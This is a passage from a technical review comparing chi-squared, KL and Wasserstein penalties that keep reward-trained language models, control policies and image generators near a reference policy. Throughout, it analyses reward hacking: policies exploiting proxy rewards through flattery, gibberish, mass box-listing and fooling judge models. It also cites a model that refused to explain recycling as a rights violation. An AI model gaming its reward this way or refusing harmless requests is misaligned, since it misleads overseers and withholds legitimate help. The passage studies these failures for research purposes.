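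In all five settings, the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone brings the true reward well below the reference policy's. The exploiting policies usually reach situations that the reference policy would hardly ever reach. For example, human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp and stay there. Chi-squared should handle these exploits best, because its penalty rises steeply as situations become rarer under the reference policy. None of the settings includes an exploit that is already common under the reference policy, such as flattery in the chatbot example. A chi-squared penalty can favour exploits of that kind.

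### The language-model trial

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned on example answers. A 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained five policies with different random seeds at each penalty coefficient.

At its best coefficient, the chi-squared penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and the policies trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL, so the 0.13 difference between their medians could be noise.

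The difference is clearer across coefficients. The table gives median true rewards.

| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

Chi-squared beat the reference at five coefficient settings, which span a factor of 100, while KL beat it at only two. This matters because designers have to choose a coefficient without seeing the true reward. With chi-squared, they can set it much further above the best value than with KL and still beat the reference. Setting it too low is risky under both penalties, since performance drops sharply just below the best value. Dividing the best coefficient by about three lost 2.9 points under chi-squared and 4.1 under KL.

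Laidlaw and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained policies' answers with the reference's. At the best coefficients, the chi-squared policies won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons, with a median of 52.8%. The KL policies had a median win rate of 51.5%, but their win rates ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of the five had collapsed.

This collapse hardly shows in the "true" reward. The five scores have a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can be below about 16.0. The collapsed policy therefore scored almost as well as the reference, even though GPT-4o-mini preferred the reference's answers 88% of the time. One of the two judges was badly wrong, plausibly the larger reward model, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies could exploit it too with enough optimisation.

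The paper illustrates the failure with a prompt asking why whales migrate. A policy trained with a KL penalty can answer with nonsensical text, while one trained with a chi-squared penalty stays closer to the reference policy's answer. The paper attributes this difference to the chi-squared penalty rising more steeply for rare outputs, as described in the previous section. It does not count how often nonsense appeared or classify it, so we cannot tell whether the chi-squared policies avoided exploits altogether or used less conspicuous ones.

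There is also a problem with the KL baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues added each penalty to the training loss as a term computed on sampled answers:

$$\text{KL: }\lambda\left(\log t+\tfrac{1}{t}-1\right)\qquad\text{chi-squared: }\lambda\left(t+\tfrac{1}{t}-2\right)$$

where t is the density ratio. Both terms have the right average, but training follows their gradients. Differentiating with respect to the log-probability of the sampled answer gives λ(1 − 1/t) for the first and λ(t − 1/t) for the second. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the first is the gradient of forward KL. The second is the gradient of forward KL plus half the chi-squared divergence.

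If the code follows these formulas, the trial compared forward KL with a mixture of forward KL and chi-squared, and did not test the standard reverse-KL penalty. Forward KL does little to discourage rare outputs, which might explain the nonsense. The KL term's downward push on an answer never exceeds λ, however high its ratio. At the two best coefficients, chi-squared pushes harder than KL on answers with a ratio above about 30, and more gently on the rest.

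### Penalising visited states instead of actions

In the other four settings, Laidlaw and colleagues also varied whether the penalty compared the two policies' actions in each state or their occupancy measures. They computed the occupancy measures over either states alone or state-action pairs.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, at the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

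| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
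| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The two gridworld figures for KL occupancy penalties come from the full list of coefficients. The paper's summary table has 7.07 and 6.86, which are the results for a coefficient ten times higher than the best one.

The difference between penalizing actions and penalizing states and actions is clearest in glucose control. Neither KL nor chi-squared improved on the reference policy when the penalty applied only to actions, but both came close to a policy trained on the true reward when it applied to states and actions. Switching from actions to states and actions gained about 25,000 points, while switching from KL to chi-squared gained at most 3,700.

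The reason is the slow drift described in the first section. An action penalty is very small for slightly low doses, but an occupancy penalty is large because the reference policy rarely reaches the glucose levels that result.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects action penalties built from any f-divergence. For any correlation between 0 and 1 and any increasing function of the divergence, there is a task in which some policy beats the reference on the penalised objective but earns less true reward. Their construction is easy to follow with numbers, which are our own calculations for ρ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99:

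1. The proxy and true rewards agree in three quarters of runs, where the policy's choices make no difference.
2. In nearly all the other runs, the agent starts in a good state, worth +1 in true reward but −1 under the proxy. It can move to a bad state, worth −1 in true reward and +1 under the proxy, and can never return.
3. The reference leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step. The new policy leaves with probability 2%.
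4. This raises the average proxy reward by 0.083 and lowers the true reward by 0.083.

With the square-root penalty and the coefficient from the theorem, the penalty on the new policy is only 0.025 when it compares actions. This is less than the policy's proxy gain, so the new policy raises the objective. When the penalty compares occupancy measures, it is 0.145, which is more than the gain, so the new policy lowers the objective. The penalties differ because the two policies make almost the same choice at each step, but the new one spends a third more time in the bad state.

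A penalty on actions and a penalty on occupancy are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. If we treat each token as a separate action, the two KL penalties are still equal up to a constant factor, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This equality no longer holds for an agent that uses tools or has long conversations, because it can reach the same situation by several routes and gets unpredictable responses. The choice between the two penalties will matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks.

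Occupancy penalties are harder to compute because no formula gives the occupancy measure of a complicated policy. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's situations and actions from the reference's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and they use this estimate to calculate a penalty, which they subtract from the proxy reward. They cap the chi-squared penalty because it can become very large, and without a cap, numerical errors stopped the training. Making the cap ten times higher or lower changed little, but any situation extreme enough to reach the cap receives less than the full chi-squared penalty.

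### How much of the gain belongs to chi-squared?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in 13 matched pairs across the five settings, and chi-squared had the higher median in eight. It did better in all four comparisons of states and actions, the version the theorem covers most generally. The theorem also covers states alone if the rewards don't depend on actions, and in the states-only comparisons each penalty did better in two of the four settings. With action penalties, chi-squared did better in traffic and the language-model trial and worse in the other three settings. Many of these gaps are no larger than the variation between seeds. The largest clear gap is in the gridworld, which is also the simplest setting.

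Laidlaw and colleagues tried about twice as many coefficients for KL as for chi-squared in the four control tasks. The extra attempts should favour KL when only the best result counts, so chi-squared's lead on states and actions is probably not an artefact of tuning.

The coefficient sweeps also suggest, indirectly, that policies in traffic either use the exploit fully or not at all. With a KL penalty on states and actions, the median true reward rose from about −53,000 at a coefficient of 0.00005 to −1,250 at 0.0001. With a chi-squared penalty, the median made a similar jump between 0.00001 and 0.00002, although the spread at 0.00002 suggests that two of the five runs still used the exploit. At 0.00004, all five avoided it. Both penalties can therefore stop cars from blocking the ramp, but at different coefficients.

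The glucose results are different. As the KL coefficient on states and actions increased from 0.0003 to 0.015, the median rose steadily from about −498,000 to −49,000. This would fit a policy that still underdoses patients, but less severely. That is a guess, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not record what the policies did at each coefficient.

The experiments also didn't match the policies on proxy reward or on distance from the reference. The results show that a chi-squared penalty can give a better true reward, but not that it produces a different exploit at the same level of optimisation. The theory predicts such a difference when exploits vary in rarity. It also predicts an advantage for chi-squared when reward errors are heavy-tailed, where Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail. These experiments don't directly test either prediction.

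### A visual reasoning task where chi-squared did worse

Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *SpatialThinker*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 7,000 multiple-choice questions about where objects are in a picture. The reward combined the correctness of the answer with checks on its format and on the objects the model listed. They compared three versions on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning scored in percentages.

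| Penalty | Counting | Relations | Depth | Distance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 70.2 | 71.9 |
| Chi-squared | 64.5 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| KL | 68.5 | 73.5 | 79.7 | 72.8 | 73.7 |

All three trained versions beat the untrained model's overall score of 60.0. The chi-squared version scored 8.5 points lower than the KL version on depth and 6.6 lower on distance, and it did worse than the version with no penalty on every subtask.

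The visual comparison is hard to interpret because both penalties used a coefficient of 0.01. In the language-model trial, the best chi-squared coefficient was about 30 times smaller than the best KL coefficient, so at 0.01 chi-squared may have held the visual model too close to its starting point. At 0.008, the nearest coefficient tested with both penalties in the language-model trial, chi-squared scored 16.71 and KL scored 12.73. A stronger penalty helps when the proxy is easy to exploit but hurts when the reward is mostly reliable, so the two results need not conflict. Testing a range of chi-squared coefficients on the visual task would help settle this.

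The comparison also measures accuracy under a reward that Batra and colleagues had already repaired. An earlier version gave the model credit for drawing boxes close to objects' true positions. The model learned to list large numbers of boxes, since some would match by luck, and its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 74.9% to 23.7%. Their standard recipe includes a KL penalty at 0.01, so the model probably learned this exploit despite a KL penalty.

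They fixed the exploit by changing the reward. Penalising the model for listing the wrong number of objects and relations brought accuracy back to 61.7%. Rewarding box positions only when the final answer was correct, and only for objects relevant to the question, raised it to 76.3%. They did not test a chi-squared penalty against the original exploit, which would have been more relevant here.

### When the reference policy is poor

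Every anchoring penalty relies on the reference policy being worth staying near. The theorem measures gains relative to the reference policy and excludes anything that policy never does. If the only way to improve requires reaching a situation the reference never reaches, the theorem cannot guarantee any gain. Laidlaw and colleagues can guarantee a nearly optimal policy only when the reference is already nearly optimal.

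In the pandemic task, the penalties kept the score from falling to −29.57, but the best penalised policy achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over the reference policy. The reference scored −12.26, the best penalised policy scored −10.24, and a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. In traffic and glucose control, where the reference was closer to the best known policy, the best penalised policy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement.

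Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, accept that a penalty can produce a good policy from a flawed reward if the reference policy performs well enough, and they cite Laidlaw and colleagues for the benefit of changing the divergence. Their own work addresses tasks where no such reference exists. Even with a poor reference, a strong penalty can stop the policy from getting much worse, so their claim is narrower than saying that all penalties fail without a good reference.

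Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the reference policy for comparison instead of keeping the trained policy close to it. They train a policy on the proxy reward, ask people to compare its runs with the reference's, learn a correction to the proxy from the answers, and repeat. The correction is designed to leave the proxy's scores unchanged unless it ranked a pair of runs wrongly. In that case, it is designed to lower the worse run's score in preference to raising the better one's, on the assumption that most exploits come from overrated behaviour. They report that on a suite of reward-hacking benchmarks this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A mediocre reference is enough, because it only has to reveal where the behaviour that the proxy scores highest is worse than the reference's.

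A reference can also be a poor guide because it only predicts what a trusted policy would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) proves that a KL constraint becomes unreliable for controlling an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. An uncertain predictor assigns some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take, and even when that probability is small, the reverse KL penalty can be too weak to prevent them. The paper describes current systems as too weak to show this failure exactly, but it reports evidence from fine-tuning a language model that the result may be relevant in practice. It proposes replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". A chi-squared penalty would penalize those improbable actions more heavily, but it would still depend on the same predictor's estimates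 of their probability.

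## What happens when language models are trained under each penalty in turn?

Since 2023, researchers have replaced the standard reverse-KL penalty with other divergences in several language-model trials. The early trials showed a trade-off between reward and variety. In a 2026 trial, researchers compared seven penalties on one model, including a Wasserstein penalty that accounts for meaning. The results differed greatly between penalties when the model summarised posts, but only slightly in dialogue. Researchers did not count exploits by kind in any of these trials, so the evidence on what form exploitation takes comes from theory, a few sample outputs and some indirect measurements.

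### The trade-off between reward and variety

In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 towards a fixed target distribution, varying the divergence they minimised. In their sentiment task, the target was the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty, where the reward was the log of a classifier's probability that a text is positive. At β = 0.1, this target weights each text by the tenth power of that probability.

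Training with reverse KL gave the most positive texts, but it moved the policy far from the original model and lowered the entropy of its outputs. Across the tasks, reverse KL generally scored high on the desired property and low on variety, forward KL did the opposite, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence fell in between. On the sentiment task, the order of the penalties stayed the same as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

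Two other results complicate this pattern. When Go and colleagues asked for texts containing a rare word, forward KL gave the worst fit, even when fit was measured by forward KL, probably because its gradient estimates were noisy. When the policy had enough capacity to match the target exactly, training with reverse KL reduced its entropy early on, but the policy could then recover it. This recovery supports the earlier point that reverse KL drops peaks mainly when the policy is too restricted.

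Each comparison kept the target the same, so these runs do not test the effect of changing the anchoring penalty. The sentiment task also could not reveal over-optimisation, because the same classifier supplied both the reward and the final score.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to other divergences. Its method, f-DPO, replaces the implied reward β log t with βf′(t). It leaves out pure chi-squared because of the cut-off at zero.

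Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. In their notation, α runs from 0 at reverse KL to 1 at forward KL, the opposite of the convention used earlier. The last column gives the share of word pairs in the outputs that are distinct.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
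| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Accuracy here is presumably the share of test comparisons in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer, so guessing would score 50%. If so, the forward-KL policy learned little about people's preferences.

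Wang and colleagues appear to have used the same β for every divergence, which makes the gain in variety hard to interpret. Suppose β is 0.1 and the data imply a reward gap of 1 between two answers. Under reverse KL, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's must be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large for the preferred answer as for the rejected one. Under forward KL, the policy can keep the preferred answer's probability unchanged and cut the rejected answer's to an eleventh of its reference value. The forward-KL policy may therefore be more varied simply because it has changed less.

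Applying the same penalty to more questions can produce a similar trade-off. In the SQL trials described earlier, Li and colleagues normally applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty only to questions the model already answered reliably. When they applied it to every question, pass@16 on the Bird test rose from 72.4 to 76.6, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 62.8 to 57.4, below the 58.5 of a run with no penalty.

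### Divergences between good and bad answers

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also offers a choice of f-divergences, but doesn't use them as anchoring penalties. For each prompt, the method samples a group of answers and splits them into those that score above the group's average and those that score below it. Training then increases the chosen f-divergence between the two sets. The tie to the reference is still of the KL type, because the method measures each answer by β log t.

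Haldar and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to the highest available reward with any of their divergences. If a reward model mistakenly scores one kind of answer highest, every version should therefore converge on that kind of answer.

Haldar and colleagues used a learned reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, then tested it with attacks that add optimised strings of tokens to such requests. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time after ordinary GRPO, 56% after the total variation version and 1.5% after the chi-squared version. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, and the differences are not direct evidence about anchoring penalties.

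The paper also gives an example of an exploit. After GRPO training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, saying it could not support anything that violates human rights. Haldar and colleagues call this blanket refusal. But the 1.5B model's robustness score was also lowest after GRPO, at 12.3 out of 100. Under the paper's scoring rule, that means at least three quarters of attacks succeeded, averaged over two tests, so the model cannot have refused everything.

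Adding human comparisons of answers to the training helped more than changing the divergence. On the 1.5B model, the overall score was 17 with GRPO, 27 with the chi-squared version, and 46 when comparisons made up half of the chi-squared objective.

An f-divergence penalty would do little to discourage refusals that are already common under the reference, but a penalty based on distance in content could discourage them strongly.

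### How the Wasserstein penalty works

Na and colleagues build a Wasserstein penalty in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They illustrate it with a vocabulary of cat, kitten, dog and table. Given a picture of a small cat, the reference policy answers "cat", one trained policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". The KL divergence from the reference is infinite for both trained policies, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both. Only the Wasserstein distance is smaller for the policy that answers "kitten" than for the one that answers "table".

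The method computes a penalty for each token in four steps:

1. Before training, it measures the distance C between the embeddings of each pair of tokens in the starting model. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings.
2. At each position in an answer, it compares the next-token probabilities of the policy and the reference, and looks for the cheapest plan γ that rearranges one into the other. An exact solution would take too long, so the method adds a bonus for spreading probability over several destinations. This gives the Sinkhorn distance,

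$$\min_{\gamma}\;\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}C_{ij}-\frac{1}{\lambda}H(\gamma)$$

where H is entropy and a larger λ means a smaller bonus.

3. The best plan has the form γᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp(−λCᵢⱼ) vⱼ. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds u and v by repeatedly rescaling the rows to match the policy and the columns to match the reference.
4. The quantity φᵢ = (1/λ) log uᵢ is the dual variable for token i. Training subtracts βφᵢ from the reward whenever the policy samples that token.

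The dual variable φ is the rate at which the distance grows as the policy gives a token more probability, up to a constant shared by all tokens. It plays the same role as the marginal penalty f′(t) for an f-divergence. But f′(t) depends only on the token's own density ratio, while φ also depends on which other tokens are nearby and how probable they are.

The paper prints φ with a minus sign, which contradicts its own derivation. The code probably has the right sign, since the Wasserstein penalty rose with the KL penalty during training (correlation 0.917).

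To save computation, Na and colleagues treat all but the 512 nearest neighbours of each token as infinitely far away. They also keep only the 128 most likely tokens from each distribution, plus the sampled one, and pool the rest. With these shortcuts, training takes only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty. But the penalty for a jump to an unrelated token probably depends partly on the shortcuts, not just on the distance in meaning.

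### Where a Wasserstein penalty moves probability

Na and colleagues do not work out which exploits their penalty would favour, so the derivation and numbers in this subsection are our own. For simplicity, we treat each whole answer as one output and leave out the entropy bonus.

The Wasserstein distance is already a minimum over transport plans, so we can choose the policy and the plan together:

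$$\max_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\gamma}\big[R(y)-\beta\,c(y,y')\big]$$

The only constraint is that the starting points y′ follow the reference policy. We can therefore find the best destination for each piece of the reference's probability separately. A piece that starts at y′ goes to

$$y^*(y')=\arg\max_y\big\{R(y)-\beta\,c(y,y')\big\}$$

The penalty does not depend on the reference probability of the output the policy moves to, so it is no larger for a rare output than for a common one at the same distance.

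The chatbot in the earlier example gets a proxy reward of 0 for ordinary answers, 1 for flattery and 3 for gibberish. We now assume that flattery is at distance 1 from ordinary answers and gibberish is at distance 5 from both.

At β = 0.6, an ordinary answer is worth 0 if it stays unchanged, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it becomes flattery, and 3 − 3 = 0 if it becomes gibberish, so all ordinary answers become flattery. At β = 0.3, the three values are 0, 0.7 and 1.5, so ordinary answers become gibberish. Flattery also becomes gibberish, because that change is worth 1.5 and staying unchanged is worth 1.

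| β | Ordinary | Flattery | Gibberish | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (same as reference) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 9.9% | 90.1% | 2.80 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |

The policy in the second row has almost the same proxy reward as the four policies compared earlier, so it can be fairly compared with them. Its exploits are almost all flattery, even more so than under chi-squared, where flattery made up 91.7% of answers.

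The Wasserstein penalty favours flattery because it is close to ordinary answers, whereas chi-squared favoured it because it was common. As β falls, probability first moves to the output with the most extra reward per unit of distance, which is flattery at 1, compared with 0.6 for gibberish. If gibberish were only at distance 2, its ratio would be 1.5, and probability would move straight from ordinary answers to gibberish.

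A rare exploit that is close in meaning to ordinary answers therefore incurs only a small penalty. Suppose a misspelling that the reference almost never produces raises the score by 0.5 and is at distance 0.1 from ordinary answers. As β falls, the misspelling would replace all ordinary answers at β = 5, well before flattery became worth more than an ordinary answer at β = 1. Flattery would replace the misspelling when β fell to about 0.56. A chi-squared penalty would practically rule out the misspelling.

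By the same argument, if the proxy reward never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the policy cannot gain more than L times its Wasserstein distance from the reference, and at any β above L it stays at the reference. But some reward models can give very different scores to texts that differ by a few tokens, which makes L large and the bound loose.

The Wasserstein penalty also breaks the rule that equally rewarded outputs keep their relative odds from the reference policy. If every program that passes a test scores 1, the policy moves the probability of each failing program to the nearest passing one. The designers' choice of distance measure determines whether that program is a genuine solution or a trick.

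The entropy bonus makes these switches more gradual. With it, a piece that starts at y′ spreads over all outputs in proportion to exp(λ(R(y)/β − c(y, y′))). At β = 0.6 and λ = 10, the chatbot writes gibberish only 0.2% of the time. At λ = 1, it does so 24% of the time, because the bonus rewards spreading out even to distant and rare outputs. These values of λ are not comparable with those in the paper, because the distances have different units.

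A penalty on tokens only approximates one on whole answers. Inserting "not" adds one token but can reverse an answer's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every token. The names of two towns may also have close embeddings, even if replacing one with the other makes the answer false.

### Seven penalties on one model

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to respond in dialogue. They used the same reinforcement-learning settings for all seven penalties but tuned β for each. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' outputs with those of the reference and of the reverse-KL policy. Win rates are percentages. The last column gives the dialogue models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions that test conversation and instruction-following.

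| Penalty | Summaries, against reference | Summaries, against reverse KL | Dialogue, against reference | Dialogue, against reverse KL | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 | 4.27 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 | 4.14 |
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – | 4.00 |
| α-divergence (α = ½) | 72.4 | 30.4 | 79.2 | 52.4 | 4.26 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 4.20 |
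| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 | 4.07 |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 | 4.25 |

The α-divergence with α = ½ is twice the squared Hellinger distance, so the table covers all the penalties discussed so far.

Each win rate comes from five batches of 50 prompts. With 250 comparisons, the standard error is about 2 points for a win rate near 90% and 2.5 points near 80%. The Wasserstein policy's lead over chi-squared on summaries could therefore be due to chance, but the gaps between the top three penalties and the bottom three are too large for that. The batches do not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

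On summaries, the ranking of the f-divergences matches the theory about rare outputs. Chi-squared does best, reverse KL comes next, and the divergences that penalize rare outputs only weakly do worst. But Na and colleagues include each f-divergence penalty in the reward in a form that has the right average but the wrong gradient for every divergence except reverse KL. For forward KL, this form slightly rewards tokens that the policy already overuses, so its poor result may be due more to the implementation than to the divergence.

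In dialogue, the gaps are much smaller, with win rates against the reference ranging from 74.4% to 85.2%. The order of the penalties is also different, and it changes from test to test. Chi-squared beats the reference about as often as forward KL does, but it wins only 34.4% of comparisons with the reverse-KL policy, while forward KL wins 56.4%. On MT-Bench, reverse KL comes last and forward KL third.

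The choice of β may explain part of the difference between tasks. Na and colleagues tried eight values from 0.0001 to 0.5 for each penalty and reported the best model among those that trained stably. For forward KL, they chose 0.05 on summaries and a value 500 times smaller, 0.0001, on dialogue. The dialogue policy therefore probably had almost no penalty. It still did well, which suggests that this reward model was hard to exploit in one pass through the data, or that GPT-4o made the same errors as the reward model. A run with no penalty would have helped to settle this.

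Na and colleagues also tested a wider range of β on dialogue. The Wasserstein policies beat the reference across a broad range of values, while training with the f-divergence penalties was stable only in narrow ranges. Ease of tuning may matter more than slightly better results at the best setting, as with chi-squared in the trials by Laidlaw and colleagues.

The Wasserstein method is also sensitive to the number of Sinkhorn iterations. On summaries, its win rate against reverse KL fell from 60.8% to 32.8% when Na and colleagues cut the iterations from 10 to 5. Raising them to 30, which should make the distance more accurate, gave 53.6%. The drop from 60.8% to 53.6% could be noise, but it makes the size of the original lead uncertain. With the larger Gemma-7B model, the Wasserstein policy won 53.2% of comparisons with reverse KL.

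The Wasserstein penalty also had a small advantage in code generation, where the reward depended on whether programs ran and how many tests they passed. CodeGemma-7B solved 7.8% of 5,000 problems before reinforcement learning, 8.3% after training with reverse KL and 8.8% after training with the Wasserstein penalty. The reward rose along with the share of problems solved, so there was no sign of over-optimisation.

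### What the outputs show about exploits

Na and colleagues' closest measure of form is the average distance between the embeddings of a policy's ten most likely next tokens at each step. On summaries, it was 3.59 with the Wasserstein penalty and 3.78 with reverse KL. This fits the prediction that a Wasserstein penalty keeps probability among related words, though the difference is only about 5%. Smaller token penalties were only weakly correlated with whole answers being closer in meaning to the reference's answers. The correlations were 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue for Wasserstein, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL.

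Na and colleagues print one pair of outputs for each of two tasks, comparing reverse KL with the Wasserstein penalty. In the summarising example, a driver gets revenge on a tailgater by letting the gate of an apartment complex close in front of him. The reverse-KL summary adds an age for the tailgater and a minor collision, neither of which is in the post. The Wasserstein summary strings together phrases from the post, much like the output of the "smart copiers" that Ziegler and colleagues found, but it wrongly describes the gate as rising to block the tailgater, when it came down. GPT-4o preferred the Wasserstein summary.

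In the dialogue example, an adopted person asks for a letter to their birth mother. The Wasserstein policy writes the letter, but the reverse-KL policy only gives advice on writing one. A reward model could easily overrate the reverse-KL answer because it is fluent and on topic, but the paper does not give its score, so we cannot tell whether it was an exploit or an ordinary mistake.

Neither example contains gibberish, and two pairs are too few to show what is typical. Na and colleagues give no samples from the forward-KL and total variation policies, which lost to the reference on most summaries. Those policies might have found high-scoring nonsense, or their training might have broken down, as Na and colleagues suggest when they blame unstable probability ratios. The proxy reward would help distinguish these explanations, since only an exploiting policy should score well on it, but the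 paper does not report it for the seven policies.

A high win rate is just as ambiguous. GPT-4o may have preferred the outputs because the policy avoided exploits, or because it found exploits that also work on GPT-4o. If a penalty led the policy to produce confident false claims instead of obvious gibberish, the win rate might rise without the answers becoming more useful.

The choice of judge can completely hide an exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Policies could earn high scores from that judge, but evaluation with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed similar reward hacking at every coefficient. Na and colleagues measured win rates with GPT-4o, which played no part in training, but they used no other judge and did not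 check the win rates against human readers.

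## What do reward-tuned image generators exploit under different penalties?

Exploits in images are often easy to see, and researchers who tune image generators describe them more fully than researchers who tune language models do. But most of their comparisons change the whole training method along with the penalty, and the penalties they call "KL" and "Wasserstein" often have almost the same formula. The clearest evidence comes from trials that compare policies at the same proxy reward.

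### Image generators and their exploits

Diffusion and flow models make an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. To train a flow model, developers mix a clean image x₀ with noise ε, which gives x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τε for a time τ between 0 and 1. A network receives the mixture and the prompt and learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and follows the predicted velocities back to τ = 0.

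Some rewards for image generators are automatic checks. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and text-rendering rewards check whether software can read the requested words in the image. A picture can pass these checks and still look terrible. Other rewards, such as PickScore, come from models trained on people's choices between images.

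In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) show an early example of collapse. They tuned the image generator SDXL on PickScore and asked for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The original model varied the pose and background between random seeds, but the tuned model gave nearly the same picture each time. They prove that this collapse is inevitable without regularisation. They call it reward hacking, but in the terms used here it is diversity collapse.

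Other exploits make individual pictures worse. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for readable text without an effective safeguard, and the model produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. In similar trials in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), tuned models simplified the scene and put a large caption in the middle. The paper's video models produced garish colours, blur or grid patterns.

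These exploits differ in the properties described in the first section. A policy that repeats one picture is highly concentrated. Noise and grid patterns are far from normal images, while a large central caption is ordinary content that the reference model probably produces quite often.

### What the usual penalty measures

Computing the probability that a diffusion model gives to a finished image is impractical, so developers can't calculate the density ratio directly. Most methods instead penalise the squared difference between the two models' velocities:

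$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|v_\pi(x_\tau,\tau)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_\tau,\tau)\right\|^2\right]$$

This becomes a KL divergence if the sampler adds Gaussian noise at every step. From the same noisy image, each model's next step then follows a bell curve, and the two curves differ only in their centres. The KL divergence between them is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance. Adding this up over all steps, with suitable weights, gives the KL divergence between whole sampling paths. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that this only sets an upper limit on the divergence between the finished images. The chain rule for KL shows what fills the gap:

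$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{images})+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths leading to the same image})\right]$$

The last term penalises the policy for reaching the same images through different intermediate steps. Suppose a reference sampler adds standard normal noise in each of two steps, and the policy does the same but also adds 2 in the first step and subtracts 2 in the second. The policy and the reference produce the same distribution of results, but the path divergence is 2²/2 + 2²/2 = 4. The penalty is even less closely tied to the divergence between final images in many of the faster training methods, which compare velocities on artificially noised images and choose the time weights by rule of thumb.

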